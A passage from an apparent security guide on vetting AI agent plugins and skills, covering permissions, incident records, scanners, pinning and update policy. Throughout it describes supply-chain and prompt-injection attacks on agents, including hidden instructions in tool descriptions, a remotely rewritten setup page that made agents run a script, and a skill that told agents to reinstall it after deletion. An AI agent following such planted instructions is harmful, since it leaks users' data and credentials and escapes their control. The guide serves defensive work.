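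Since few servers have manifests, Bühler and colleagues had AI models write them from the source code, and report that 80.9% were accurate. They sent manifests to the maintainers of 96 servers, but the figure is based only on the 17 who accepted them and the four who rejected them. In a separate check against 48 handwritten manifests, 28 were identical. Most of the errors were missing capabilities, which would have made the container block something the server needed.

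AgentBound also installs the server's package before it restricts network access. Code that runs during installation could therefore send out any secrets already in the container. A company can avoid this by installing the package in advance, in a container with no secrets, and adding the token only when it starts the server with the network restricted.

SkillScope looks for actions that go beyond the user's request. It maps the steps in a skill's instructions and scripts, has an AI model write requests that would trigger each suspicious step, and runs the skill with and without that step. It counts a step as excessive if the user didn't authorize it or the task succeeds without it. SkillScope confirmed such steps in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or 9.6%. A manual check of 300 of these skills found that about 94% were flagged correctly. One flagged skill, deep-work, was supposed to chart the user's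 working hours but also told the agent to send network settings and command history to an outside recipient.

SkillScope then rewrites the skill so that the step runs only when the request requires it. In tests on 95 skills, this cut excessive actions from 472 to 54, and all 249 legitimate tasks still worked. When the steps were deleted instead, only 144 of the tasks worked. However, 13 of the rewritten skills still led to excessive actions, partly because the new conditions are often more text in `SKILL.md`, which the model can fail to follow. SkillScope is therefore useful for repairing a carelessly written skill, but it is a poor substitute for a container when the author may be malicious.

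*SkillGuard* (2026) proposes a skill manifest that lists each permission and specifies whether the agent should allow it, ask the user or refuse. Skill authors could use it to declare much that `allowed-tools` can't express.

MAP checks each command just before it is sent to the database and blocks any that exceeds the server's assigned level. It lets through messages in formats it doesn't recognize, and a server limited to reading can still read every table its account can access. A separate database account with narrow permissions is simpler and can restrict individual tables. MAP is most useful when several servers have to share an account.

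### What an excessive request reveals

Excessive requests often result from how the service divides its permissions rather than from the maintainer's choices. In Gmail, for instance, any permission that allows saving drafts also allows sending, so a maintainer whose email plugin only writes drafts has to ask for both. Microsoft's mail service separates the two, so the same request there would be harder to justify.

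Even a suitable scope can release more data than a plugin needs. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined 218 apps that connect to Google, Trello, Slack and GitHub, and noted that many need only specific parts of the data they receive. It proposes a program on the user's device that removes the unneeded data before it reaches the app.

Databases have long offered fine-grained permissions, so a maintainer who recommends a superuser account for reading three tables could have recommended a more limited one. The most likely explanation is convenience, because full access spares the maintainer from answering questions about errors. Requesting too much access suggests carelessness, but it is weak evidence of malice because honest maintainers do it so often. Suppose a reviewer thinks a database server has a 5% chance of being malicious. If every malicious server and 81.5% of honest ones requested too much access,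 an excessive request would raise that chance only to about 6%.

A narrow request is better evidence of care, since most maintainers don't bother to make one. It isn't evidence of honesty, because a malicious local plugin can get access without requesting it. Working passwords in the published code are a clearer sign of carelessness than broad permissions, because no limitation of the database explains them. Ma and colleagues found database passwords or complete login details in 46 of the 254 repositories.

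The reviewer can check whether the service offers a narrower permission and, if it does, try the plugin with that. If the plugin still works, the company can use the narrower permission even if the setup guide recommends a broader one. If it fails, the reviewer can ask the maintainer which feature needs the extra access. A maintainer who names the feature or changes the guide was probably just careless. If the maintainer can't explain why a plugin that sorts mail needs to read the whole disk, the company should reject the plugin or run it in a container that blocks that access.

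## Past incidents, advisories and scan results

A plugin's record includes past attacks and flaws, how its maintainers responded, and any scan results. A bad entry is useful evidence once the reviewer knows whether it reflects malice, theft or an honest mistake. A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks, because most plugins are new and few people have examined them.

### Where to find the record

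No single service holds the whole record, so a reviewer has to search several.

| Place | What it contains | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| OSV and GitHub's advisory database | Flaws and malicious versions, listed by package | Most skills, since they aren't in a package store |
| The CVE catalog | Flaws with a CVE number | Most malicious packages |
| The repository's issues and security page | Complaints, bug reports and the project's own advisories | Private reports, and issues the owner has deleted |
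| The marketplace page | Scan verdicts | The reason a listing disappeared |
| Security companies' incident reports | What an attack did, when, and in which versions | Attacks too small to attract a write-up |
| The publisher's profile | Everything else the account has released | The same person's other accounts |

Searching by the plugin's exact name is best, because "MCP" also has meanings in chip packaging, Linux drivers and industrial control. When He, Patel and Wang searched CVE records for "MCP" and "Model Context Protocol" to compile their list of 24 flaws, 72 of the 119 results were about something else.

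A search for vulnerabilities can miss malware. The server postmark-mcp secretly copied users' email to its author. *postmark-mcp v1.0.18*, a page by the security company ReversingLabs about one of the server's last versions, lists malware that analysts had confirmed, but also states "No known vulnerabilities detected". Both results are correct, since a vulnerability is an accidental flaw and this code did what its author intended.

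### Telling malice from theft and honest mistakes

| What happened | Typical signs | What it suggests about the maintainer |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher was malicious | A malware entry with no safe later version, often for a new package | Nothing else from this person is safe to install |
| Someone stole the account | A malware entry for a few versions of an established package | Account security was weak, but the maintainer may be honest |
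| The code had an honest flaw | A CVE or GHSA entry, usually with a fixed version | It depends on the fix time and on whether the flaw returns |

Database entries for malicious publishers and stolen accounts can look alike. OSV, a public database of flaws and malware in open-source packages, gives both identifiers that start with MAL. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) covers postmark-mcp, whose publisher was the attacker. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) covers a server from Postman, an unrelated company that makes developer tools. Postman was a victim of Shai-Hulud 2.0, an attack that spread through npm in November 2025.

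The postmark-mcp entry covers version 1.0.16 and everything after it, so no later version was safe. The Postman entry lists only versions 2.4.10, 2.4.11 and 2.4.12. One of its sources listed two of these on November 24, and another added the third the next day, so a new entry is worth checking again after a few days.

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026), a study of package registries, gives a useful rule for recognizing attacks on established npm packages. The package must have at least three versions that no advisory lists and that came out at least 30 days before the first malicious one, and npm must have removed at least one malicious version. Postmark-mcp doesn't meet the rule because its first version came out only two days before the malicious one. The rule covers both stolen accounts and authors who turned malicious after a month, so the reviewer still needs an incident report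 to tell them apart.

In June 2026, attackers released a version of Mastra, a toolkit for building AI agents, that depended on easy-day-js, a package imitating a well-known date library. Microsoft (2026) found that no earlier version of Mastra had used this package and that Mastra's repository contained no matching change. The publisher details were also unusual. These signs suggest that the attackers used a stolen account.

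After an attack with stolen credentials, a good public explanation names the malicious versions, lists the passwords and keys users should replace, and describes how the attacker got in. A maintainer who can't explain the break-in is poorly placed to prevent another, because the remedy depends on what was stolen. *A Difference Without a Distinction* reconstructs 12 such attacks between 2018 and 2026. In six, the attacker had only a publishing token, which the maintainer could cancel. In the other six, the attacker controlled the maintainer's whole registry account and could have created new tokens.

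### Repeat offenders and new accounts

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the security team Antiy CERT found 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub, disguised as legitimate ones. All of them came from a single campaign, ClawHavoc, in February 2026. Li and colleagues describe a later campaign that collected cloud credentials and the keys to other computers from developers' machines. It gained more than 1.7 million installations in July 2026 before anyone disrupted it.

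Early counts were much lower. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) examined 3,984 skills, including every skill ClawHub had hosted up to February 3. They confirmed 76 as malicious but didn't have time to check everything their scanner had flagged. Eight were still available when they published their report on February 5, even though other researchers had already reported similar skills. A marketplace listing therefore doesn't mean that the operator has cleared the skill.

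Many malicious skills come from the same few people. *MalSkillBench* collected 703 from public registries and sharing sites, and two accounts had supplied 81% of them, or about 570. Most used the same trick of telling the agent that it first had to install another program, often called something like openclaw-agent. One skill, google-workspace, linked to this program in a password-protected archive. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that attackers use such passwords to keep scanners from opening the file.

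In cases like these, checking the publisher's other releases is one of the most efficient tests. Once someone had confirmed one malicious skill from each of the two accounts, a reviewer could have rejected the rest of their skills without reading them. The eight skills still on ClawHub belonged to four accounts, three of which had more than one skill on the list.

But the check works only after somebody has caught the publisher, and attackers often upload many skills at once. Neither account had a bad record when it published its first malicious skill, and the remaining 130 or so skills came from other accounts. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also saw attackers republish the same skill under new accounts. An empty history is therefore no reason to accept a plugin, although a publisher's past incidents can be a good reason to reject one.

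### How postmark-mcp turned malicious

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email. In September 2025, someone copied the code of its official MCP server from GitHub and published it on npm as postmark-mcp. Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, found that version 1.0.16 contained one new line that added a hidden recipient to outgoing messages.

| Date (2025) | Event | Source |
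|---|---|---|
| September 15 | The first version, 1.0.0, appears on npm | Snyk |
| September 17 | Version 1.0.16 adds the hidden recipient | ThaiCERT |
| September 17 | The last known version, 1.0.18, appears | Snyk |
| By September 25 | The package is gone from npm | Snyk |
| September 26 | OSV publishes its entry | OSV |

Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) gives the package's first and last dates on npm. *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, from Thailand's national response team, ThaiCERT, gives the date of the malicious release. Koi warned that such a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it becomes malicious, but these dates put only about two days between postmark-mcp's first date on npm and its malicious release.

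Sources also differ on the number of clean releases. Koi and Postmark both give 15, but Koi's own timeline runs from 1.0.0 through 1.0.15, which would be 16 unless the publisher skipped a number. An automated check in ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp v1.0.9* labeled that version as malware too, but OSV lists only 1.0.16 and later as malicious, and Snyk found just one notable change between 1.0.15 and 1.0.18. ReversingLabs labeled 1.0.9 and a later version at about the same time, more than a week after their release, so the package's reputation by then may have influenced the verdict on 1.0.9.

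Looking into the publisher could have falsely reassured users. According to Koi, he was a software engineer in Paris who used his real name and had legitimate projects on GitHub. Snyk found 31 other npm packages under his account and advised users to consider removing those too.

A reviewer would have done better to start from Postmark's website. Postmark's documentation didn't mention the package, and the company had never published its server on npm. ReversingLabs also noted that the package listed no source code repository, which would have given a reviewer good reason to stop before reading any code.

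The damage is hard to estimate. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, but ThaiCERT put total downloads at about 1,643. Koi assumed that a fifth of the downloads were in active use and guessed that about 300 organizations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day through the server. In the code that Snyk published, the tool that sends messages from templates doesn't add the hidden recipient, so the attacker probably didn't receive every email.

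The publisher didn't answer Koi's questions and deleted the package. This prevented new installations, but copies already installed kept working. An honest maintainer whose account had been stolen would have had good reason to warn the people using them.

### What fifteen clean releases can prove

Suppose every release of a plugin has the same probability p of being malicious, regardless of what came before. The probability of 15 clean releases in a row is then (1 − p)^15. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

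p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

After 15 clean releases, as many as 18% of a publisher's releases could still be malicious, at the usual 95% confidence level. A sixteenth clean release lowers that bound only to 17%. It takes 59 clean releases to bring it below 5% and 299 to bring it below 1%, and few plugins have that many.

The 18% bound isn't an estimate of the risk from a typical release, which is much lower because most publishers are honest. A reviewer knows this from experience with publishers in general, not from these 15 releases.

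Even the 18% figure is too optimistic, because it assumes that releases are independent. An attacker who plans to publish 15 harmless versions before striking will have the same record as an honest maintainer. The record does help against impatient attackers, since someone with a 20% chance of striking at each release would have only a 3.5% chance of publishing 15 harmless versions in a row.

The calculation is also valid only if someone would have noticed a malicious release. Version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp was on npm for about a week before the attack became public. A reviewer who looked on September 20 might have counted as many as 19 releases as clean, including the malicious ones.

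How long a plugin has been in use, and by how many people, therefore matters more than its number of releases. For the email plugin, five releases over two years with thousands of users would be more reassuring than 15 releases in two days, because users would have had time to notice stolen mail. That history would still not protect against someone who had just stolen the maintainer's account.

### What the number of advisories means

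He, Patel and Wang's data has only 11 critical entries for all MCP servers, and three of them are for Anthropic's Git server. Those three entries don't show that it is the most dangerous server. Anthropic created the protocol, so its server attracts researchers, and the company has staff who can publish advisories. An unknown server with the same flaws may have no entries.

*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how many flaws can go unrecorded. The researchers' tool used AI models and code analysis to check 10,121 MCP servers and produced 27,123 reports of flaws. They tested 150 of these reports, from 100 servers, in a sandbox and confirmed 124, or 83%. If that rate held for the rest, more than 20,000 reports would be correct, though several may describe the same flaw. By contrast, He, Patel and Wang's 24 CVE records covered all MCP software.

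Not every confirmed report would lead to an advisory, because Zha and colleagues showed that the reported effect could occur, but maintainers may disagree about whether it is a flaw. Many of the reports involved combinations of tools. In one example, a server refuses to run a dangerous command directly, but an attacker can use a second tool to write the command into a file and then run the file. When Zha and colleagues reported a flaw in a popular browser server, they were first told that it was out of scope, but the same behavior was later fixed.

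Whether zero advisories is good news depends on whether anybody looked. Suppose a reviewer thinks a server has a 30% chance of containing a serious flaw. If nobody has examined it, the lack of advisories leaves that figure at 30%. If a competent auditor who finds 80% of such flaws has examined it and found nothing, the chance falls to about 8%:

(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 0.08

The reviewer should look for a published audit, a program that pays people for finding flaws, or public reports of suspected flaws that the maintainer investigated and rejected, giving reasons. If none of these exist, the reviewer should record that the plugin's security is unknown. For a small plugin, having someone examine the code may take less work than continuing to search databases.

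When a plugin has several advisories, their dates and causes are more informative than their number. Five advisories published on the same day often come from a single audit, after which the maintainer fixed everything at once. If the same mistake led to five advisories over two years, that suggests the maintainer fixes each instance without looking for others.

### When scanners disagree

A plugin's record also includes the automated scan results that marketplaces often show. The verdicts depend heavily on who does the scanning. When Holzbauer and colleagues collected the results in March 2026, scans had flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub as suspicious, compared with 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory.

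Part of that gap comes from real differences between marketplaces, but scanners also disagree about the same skills. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh.

| Scanners that flagged the skill | Skills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18,709 | 69.0% |
| One | 6,032 | 22.2% |
| Two | 1,629 | 6.0% |
| Three | 540 | 2.0% |
| Four | 168 | 0.6% |
| All five | 33 | 0.1% |

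Nearly three quarters of the flagged skills had a warning from only one scanner. All five scanners flagged only 33 skills, but if they had flagged skills independently at their usual rates, they would probably have agreed on fewer than one. Those 33 deserve a close look, though the same harmless feature can also trigger all five scanners.

The surrounding project often explains a warning. A skill for managing servers, for instance, has to use passwords and run commands. When Holzbauer and colleagues had a model compare their sample of flagged skills with the surrounding repositories, only 15 of 2,887 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

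This result is strong evidence that most warnings are false alarms, but the share of flagged skills that were malicious could be higher than 0.52%. The model read at most three code files per repository and 100 lines of each, so an attacker could have hidden code elsewhere or built a convincing project around the skill. Two researchers reviewed 18 of the repositories by hand and judged them all harmless, which, by the same formula as for clean releases, puts an upper bound of about 15% on the share that are malicious. The study left out ClawHub, where ClawHavoc took place, because its skills have no linked repository.

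False alarms outnumber real ones mainly because malicious skills are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 skills are malicious, and a scanner catches nine of them but also flags 15% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 158 skills, of which only nine (6%) are malicious. A warning from this scanner would raise the chance that a skill is malicious from 1% to 6%, which is enough to justify reading the skill but not accusing its author.

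Scanners also miss attacks, and published success rates can be misleading. *MalSkillBench* tested 12 detection tools on 3,944 malicious skills, most of which the researchers generated and confirmed in a sandbox. The best tool designed for skills caught 98.4% of those with malicious code but did far worse when the attack was in the written instructions. VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, ranked near the top on malicious skills collected from the internet and near the bottom on the full set. Its detection rate varied by as much as 66 percentage points between test sets. Most of the collected skills came from one campaign, so a tool could do well on them by recognizing a single attack.

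Other tools flagged too many harmless skills. One that the researchers borrowed from another field flagged 3,979 of 4,000. A tool like this would catch nearly every attack, but its warnings would not help anyone tell harmful skills from harmless ones.

The figures in Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' report need similar care. Their scanner's most serious warnings caught 90 to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of the 100 most popular skills on Skills.sh. But they found the malicious skills by checking what the same scanner flagged, so the test couldn't include attacks it had missed. The popular skills were also easier to clear than unknown ones.

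The reviewer should use the scanner's report to find the line that caused the warning, then ask whether the plugin needs that line to do its job. The email plugin has to read a mailbox password, so a warning about that is expected. If it sends the password to an address unrelated to the mail service, one scanner's warning is enough to stop the review, even if four others passed the plugin. The notes should include the scanner's name, the date and the exact version scanned, since a plugin can change after it passes.

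### Why one study found no tool poisoning and another found 47 cases

Tool poisoning, which means hiding instructions in a tool's description, is among the most discussed attacks on MCP. Kraishan found no cases in 14,353 servers. Padilla reported problems in this category on 47 of 414 servers, or 11.4%. The results are compatible because the studies measured different things.

| | Kraishan | Padilla |
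|---|---|---|
| Servers | From the official registry, with public source code | Running on the public internet |
| Method | Searched the code for text patterns | Sent requests to each server and examined the replies |
| What counted | Hidden instructions in tool descriptions | Hidden instructions, and tool lists that outsiders could alter or that changed unannounced |
| Accuracy for this category | Not measured, since there were no findings to check | Not reported |

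Padilla's category is much wider. One test sent a server a fake tool definition and checked whether it appeared in the server's tool list or in a later reply. Another requested the tool list twice, either 30 seconds apart or before and after using a tool, and flagged any change the server hadn't announced. A carelessly programmed server could fail either test without containing any text meant to deceive a model.

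Hidden instructions may account for only a few of the 47 affected servers. Padilla's scanner searched descriptions for known phrases, but it gave a text match alone a confidence score below 40, and its reports left out anything under 40. If the count of affected servers followed the same rule, most of the 47 must have failed a test of behavior. Padilla doesn't say how many of the 68 vulnerabilities confirmed by hand were in this category.

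Kraishan found no poisoned tool descriptions, but the scanner could extract tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories, so it had no descriptions to check in the rest. Kraishan gives an upper bound of 0.027% on the poisoning rate for all the scanned servers. Using only the 4,238 repositories, the same method gives about 0.09%, which is still very low. Both bounds assume that the scanner would detect a poisoned description, but it looked for only four patterns and could have missed instructions that were worded differently.

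Kraishan and Padilla also studied different sets of servers. Kraishan's servers had public code, which may discourage attackers from hiding instructions there. Padilla's included unfinished experiments and servers with private code. A live server can also send descriptions that don't appear in its public code, so for a remote server, the reviewer should read the tool list it actually sends.

Studies of skills show a similar disagreement over prompt injection, which is text that manipulates the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found it in 91% of their confirmed malicious skills, while *MalSkillBench* describes it as nearly absent from the 703 it collected. Much of the gap probably comes from how each team classified an instruction to install a fake program, which could count as manipulating the model or as delivering malicious code. A reviewer who reads that a plugin has "no prompt injection"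 should find out which definition the scanner used.

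## Changes after the review

A review of a plugin applies only to the version examined. A year after a company admits version 1.0.0 of the email plugin, the name may be the same but the code, the tool descriptions or the owner may have changed. Pinning, which fixes an installation to one exact version or content hash, prevents some of these changes. A content hash is a short fingerprint computed from the files, and it changes if even one character in them changes.

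| What can change | Does pinning the plugin prevent it? | What reveals a change |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Yes for a local plugin, no for a remote server | Comparing the installed files with the reviewed copy |
| Tool descriptions | Usually for a local server, no for a remote one | Comparing the tool list with a saved copy at each start |
| Remote address | No | The registry entry and the agent's network log |
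| Content the plugin fetches | No | Comparing the page with a saved copy |
| Dependencies | Only if a lock file fixes them too | Comparing the old and new lock files |
| Owner | No, but a new owner can't alter an installed copy | The list of publishers and the repository's owner ID |

Most skills have no version number that a user can pin. Red Hat (2026) warns that reinstalling a Claude Code plugin fetches whatever is on the repository's default branch at that moment, with no content hash to check it against. The simplest solution is to keep the reviewed folder in the company's own repository and install it only from there.

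A company can't pin a remote server, but it can detect some changes to it. Kraishan recommends trust on first use, in which the agent's software records the server's host when it first connects and warns the user if the host later changes. The software can also record the tool list and warn about changes to it. These checks won't catch an operator who starts copying users' mail without editing a tool description, so the limits on the server's token still matter.

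### How often MCP servers change

Kraishan's census of the official registry included 8,900 servers with more than one published version. It compared each version with the next, 37,160 pairs in all, on the three things the registry records: the server's description, its packages and its remote addresses. At least one of these changed in 51.1% of the servers. 40.6% had a silent change, in which the identifiers stayed the same but the meaning or destination changed.

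| Change | Share of the 8,900 servers |
|---|---|
| Description rewritten | 36.4% |
| Package added | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 9.4% |
| Remote address removed | 6.6% |
| Remote address moved to another host | 4.2% |

Most of the silent changes were rewritten descriptions, which occurred in 3,242 servers, about 90% of those with any silent change. These descriptions are the summaries in the registry, not the tool descriptions that the model reads, and a spelling correction counts as much as a new purpose. The 40.6% figure therefore shows how often publishers edit their listings, but is weak evidence of how often servers become dangerous.

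The census also misses the changes that matter most, because the registry records neither tool definitions nor the code of remote servers.

Most of the 370 servers that moved to another host under the same name probably did so for routine reasons, such as a change of hosting company, and Kraishan doesn't claim that any of the moves were malicious. But neither the registry nor the agent can tell a routine move from a takeover. An agent that looks up the address in the registry will follow the server to its new host without telling the user. An agent that saved the old address will keep contacting the old host, which may by then belong to somebody else. After any move, the reviewer should check again who controls the domain.

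Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, and three quarters changed within a week. Kraishan concludes that a typical review at installation describes a server that has already changed. This is too pessimistic, because the registry has no installation dates and many early changes are probably publishers correcting a new listing. Still, it seems sensible to wait a week or two before reviewing a new server, since an earlier review may soon be out of date.

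Servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding in their code (95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42). If 10% of the other servers had such a finding, about 25% of those with silent changes would have one. The ratio comes from 6,699 servers with scanned code and is unadjusted, so it doesn't account for differences in size or age. Larger and older servers had more findings in the same census, and they may also have had more reason and time to edit their listings. A silent change is therefore a reason to inspect the code, but the association isn't evidence that the change caused a flaw.

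### Skills that changed after people installed them

In June 2026, the security company AIR demonstrated how a skill can become dangerous without any change to its files. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR published a skill for building web pages, which sent the agent to an outside page that AIR controlled for setup instructions. That page was harmless when scanners examined the skill, and all the scanners AIR tried marked the skill as safe. After people had installed the skill, AIR changed the instructions on the page so that agents would run a script, which only sent the user's email address to AIR.

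AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the number, and AIR was about to launch its own marketplace. The weakness exists whatever the true number is, because a scanner that examines only the submitted files can't vet a page that its owner may rewrite the next day. The skill looked popular because it was in a repository with about 36,000 stars.

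Pinning the skill would have made no difference. A reviewer has to open every link in a skill's instructions and decide whether the agent needs it. If the linked page contains setup steps, the company can copy them into its own version of the skill and delete the link. If the skill has to read live pages, as a news summarizer does, the agent should have no access to private data in the same session.

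In the July 2026 campaign that gained more than 1.7 million installations, attackers published clones of real skills under similar names, according to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*. The clones were still harmless when they started collecting installations on Skills.sh. The attackers made them malicious on July 11, and the skills trended on the site for the rest of the month.

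The 1.7 million figure comes from the counters on Skills.sh as of August 2, and Zenity Labs, part of a security company, stresses that it isn't a count of unique users. It also includes installations from before July 11, so the number of people affected could be far lower. A company that had pinned a clean copy in June would have kept it, although that copy could still have fetched something harmful from elsewhere. Checking the publisher would have protected better, since the clones didn't come from the makers of the original skills.

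GitHub and Vercel, the company that runs Skills.sh, removed the malicious skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*. But users had to delete installed copies by hand. One skill directed the agent to edit its own standing instructions so that it would reinstall the skill if it was deleted.

A company therefore needs a list of the plugins on each machine and their versions. If a plugin turns out to be malicious, someone has to delete its folder, check the agent's settings and instructions for changes, and replace every password and key the agent could reach.

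### Plugin4Shell

Some plugin marketplaces pin each plugin to one Git commit by its 40-character hash. On September 17, 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw in how four coding agents handled these pins. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that the agents requested the pinned commit but never verified that the installed code matched it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could exploit an ambiguity in how Git looks up names to make the agent install different code while reporting the pinned version.

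*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) points out that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace an installed plugin without the user doing anything.

AIR found the flaw in May and told the vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on September 27.

| Agent | Fixed version | Vendor's response |
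|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, from June 16 | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR, but the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | OpenAI listed the new check in its changelog, and AIR verified the fix on August 12 |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported by late September | No public notice of a fix |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring the program and has moved consumer users to a successor, Antigravity CLI |

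AIR says in its headline that the flaw affected "millions of agents", but an attacker first needed control of a plugin's repository. AIR says a marketplace could block one form of the attack by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, because GitHub rejects the misleading names that this form requires. That was the form that worked on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, so most of the danger for their users came from plugins hosted outside GitHub. The restriction doesn't protect Gemini CLI. AIR sells a marketplace that it says was unaffected, which gives it a reason to emphasize the risk.

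By September 18, the flaw had no CVE number and none of the four vendors had published an advisory. A reviewer who searched the vulnerability databases wouldn't have found it, and someone who read Claude Code's release notes wouldn't have known that the update was urgent. Companies should therefore keep the agent up to date, even if they update its plugins slowly.

*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as a single line that compares the code on disk with the pin and stops the installation if they differ. A company can make the same comparison without waiting for a vendor. The command `diff -r`, given the reviewed folder and the installed one, lists every difference. It reveals a substitution whatever the cause, if somebody runs it before the agent loads the plugin.

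### Dependencies without a fixed version

Even a correctly pinned plugin can run new code if its dependencies can change. Pandey and colleagues scanned 6,309 skills and found that 2,871 declared dependencies. Of those 2,871 skills, 2,830 (98.6%) had at least one dependency without a pinned version.

Kraishan's scanner reported unpinned dependencies in only 3% of MCP servers, probably because it used a looser definition. It looked for dependencies with no limit on the version at all, so a range such as "any 2.x release" would pass. The stricter definition, which counts a range as unpinned, is more useful to a reviewer because an attacker who takes over a dependency can publish a malicious release as the next 2.x version.

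A lock file solves this for npm packages if the company installs them with `npm ci`, which uses exactly the versions in the file and stops if the file doesn't match the package's own list of dependencies. For Python, the `--require-hashes` option makes the installer reject any package whose hash isn't listed, including indirect dependencies. Neither helps if a skill's instructions tell the agent to install a package while it works. The company can prevent that by installing everything the skill needs in a container beforehand and blocking the container's access to package stores.

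### Pinning and automatic updates

Pinning a plugin to its reviewed version blocks later fixes as well as malicious updates. Automatic updating installs fixes as soon as the maintainer releases them, but it installs releases from someone who has stolen the maintainer's account just as quickly.

Which risk is greater depends on the plugin. A long delay would be dangerous for the email plugin because it reads messages from strangers, and an attacker who knows of an unrepaired flaw could exploit it by sending an email. A skill that contains only instructions for formatting reports has little to repair, so a company could leave it pinned for years. The operator of a remote server makes this choice for all its users, and a company that dislikes the operator's policy can only stop using the server.

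As a compromise, the company can wait to install a new version until it has been public for a set number of days without reports of trouble. It can roughly estimate how long to wait from past attacks.

| Attack | Time from malicious release to discovery | Would 7 days have been enough? | 14 days? | 30 days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postman's MCP server | Days at most | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| postmark-mcp | About a week | Borderline | Yes | Yes |
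| Cloned skills on Skills.sh | About three weeks | No | No | Yes |
| xz-utils | About a month | No | No | Borderline |
| event-stream | About six weeks | No | No | No |

Five cases are too few to establish the best period, and the table omits undiscovered attacks. Still, a period of two weeks would have stopped the Postman and postmark-mcp attacks, though even a month would not have stopped the event-stream attack.

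Waiting to install a new version helps only if somebody else examines it in the meantime. Security companies scan new npm packages whether or not anyone installs them, so a popular package will probably get some scrutiny within days. For a server with one star, two weeks without a reported problem may only mean that nobody has checked it.

Waiting 14 days to install an update prolongs exposure to known flaws. If maintainers of MCP servers take about 64 days on average to repair a flaw after the first public report, the wait lengthens the exposure by 22%, to 78 days. The extra days may also be more dangerous, because attackers can use the published repair to find the flaw.

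Package managers can enforce the wait. In pnpm, an alternative to npm, the `minimumReleaseAge` setting blocks versions published less than a chosen number of minutes ago, and it applies to dependencies too. A separate setting exempts named packages.

### Reviewed updates and emergency exceptions

Reading the changes before each update gives better protection than waiting, but it takes more work. The 8,900 servers in Kraishan's comparison averaged about four updates each in less than a year, so a company with 20 such servers would have to review at least 80 a year. It can reduce the work by skipping some versions and reviewing the combined changes once a month.

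The command `npm diff` shows every line that differs between two published versions of an npm package. Anyone who had used it on versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp would have seen the malicious line. Comparing versions would have been much less useful for xz-utils, where the attacker had disguised most of the backdoor as test data. An AI model can summarize a long list of changes, but the changes may contain text meant to mislead it, so the model should do this without access to private data or the ability to approve the update.

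Waiting periods and monthly reviews both need an exception for urgent repairs. The exception should let the company skip the wait but not the review, because an attacker can describe a malicious release as a security fix. Before using it, the reviewer should check three things:

- Someone other than the account that published the release has confirmed the flaw, for example the finder or a vulnerability database.
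- The release came from the usual repository and build process.
- The changes repair the flaw and do little else.

If nobody can check a security update within a day, the company can turn off the vulnerable plugin until somebody can. It also helps to decide in advance who may approve an exception and who can stand in for them, since the approver may be away when a serious flaw becomes public.

For most companies, a sensible policy for local plugins is to pin every plugin to a specific version, wait two weeks before installing ordinary updates, and read the changes to any plugin that can reach private data or credentials. Automatic updates make sense mainly for plugins that come from a well-staffed publisher and run in a container with little access, because a bad release could do only limited damage and a missed fix is the more likely problem.

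### When to review a plugin again

A new review doesn't have to repeat the whole investigation. The event that triggers it usually shows which evidence is out of date.

| Event | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A new version that the company wants to install | The changed code, the dependencies and the build record |
| A change in the tool list or a tool description | The new text, and whether the task needs any added tools |
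| A new remote host | Who controls the domain and the server |
| A new owner, publisher or release method | Who can release the plugin, and why this changed |
| An advisory for the plugin or a dependency | Whether the installed version has the flaw, and whether a repair exists |
| A malware report about another plugin from the same publisher | Every plugin from that publisher, after turning them off |
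| A request for broader permissions | Which feature needs the access |
| Another plugin added to the same agent | Whether the combination can leak private data |
| A new agent, model or sandbox setting | Which limits still apply, and how the model follows the plugin's instructions |
| Six months without any of these | Whether the maintainer is still active and answers questions |

A daily script can watch for most of these events by comparing registry entries, tool lists, publishers and lock files with the copies saved at admission, and by querying the vulnerability databases for the installed versions. It should alert a person only to differences that matter, because a company that is warned about every edited description will soon ignore all the warnings. A moved host or an unfamiliar publisher justifies turning the plugin off until someone has investigated, while a reworded registry summary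 can wait for the next scheduled review.

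## Deciding whether to admit a plugin

A review ends with one of three decisions: admit the plugin, admit it with limits, or refuse it. The reviewer can get there in five steps:

1. Identify the exact version that would run.
2. Find the least access with which the plugin can do its task.
3. Refuse the plugin if it fails any minimum condition for that access.
4. Weigh the remaining evidence against the damage the plugin could do.
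5. Record the decision, the limits and the date of the next review.

The reviewer checks what a plugin can access first, because that determines how much they need to know about its maintainer. A company can accept a stranger's text formatter if the formatter runs in a container with no network access, but it shouldn't accept a stranger's plugin that sends payments.

### The version and the access

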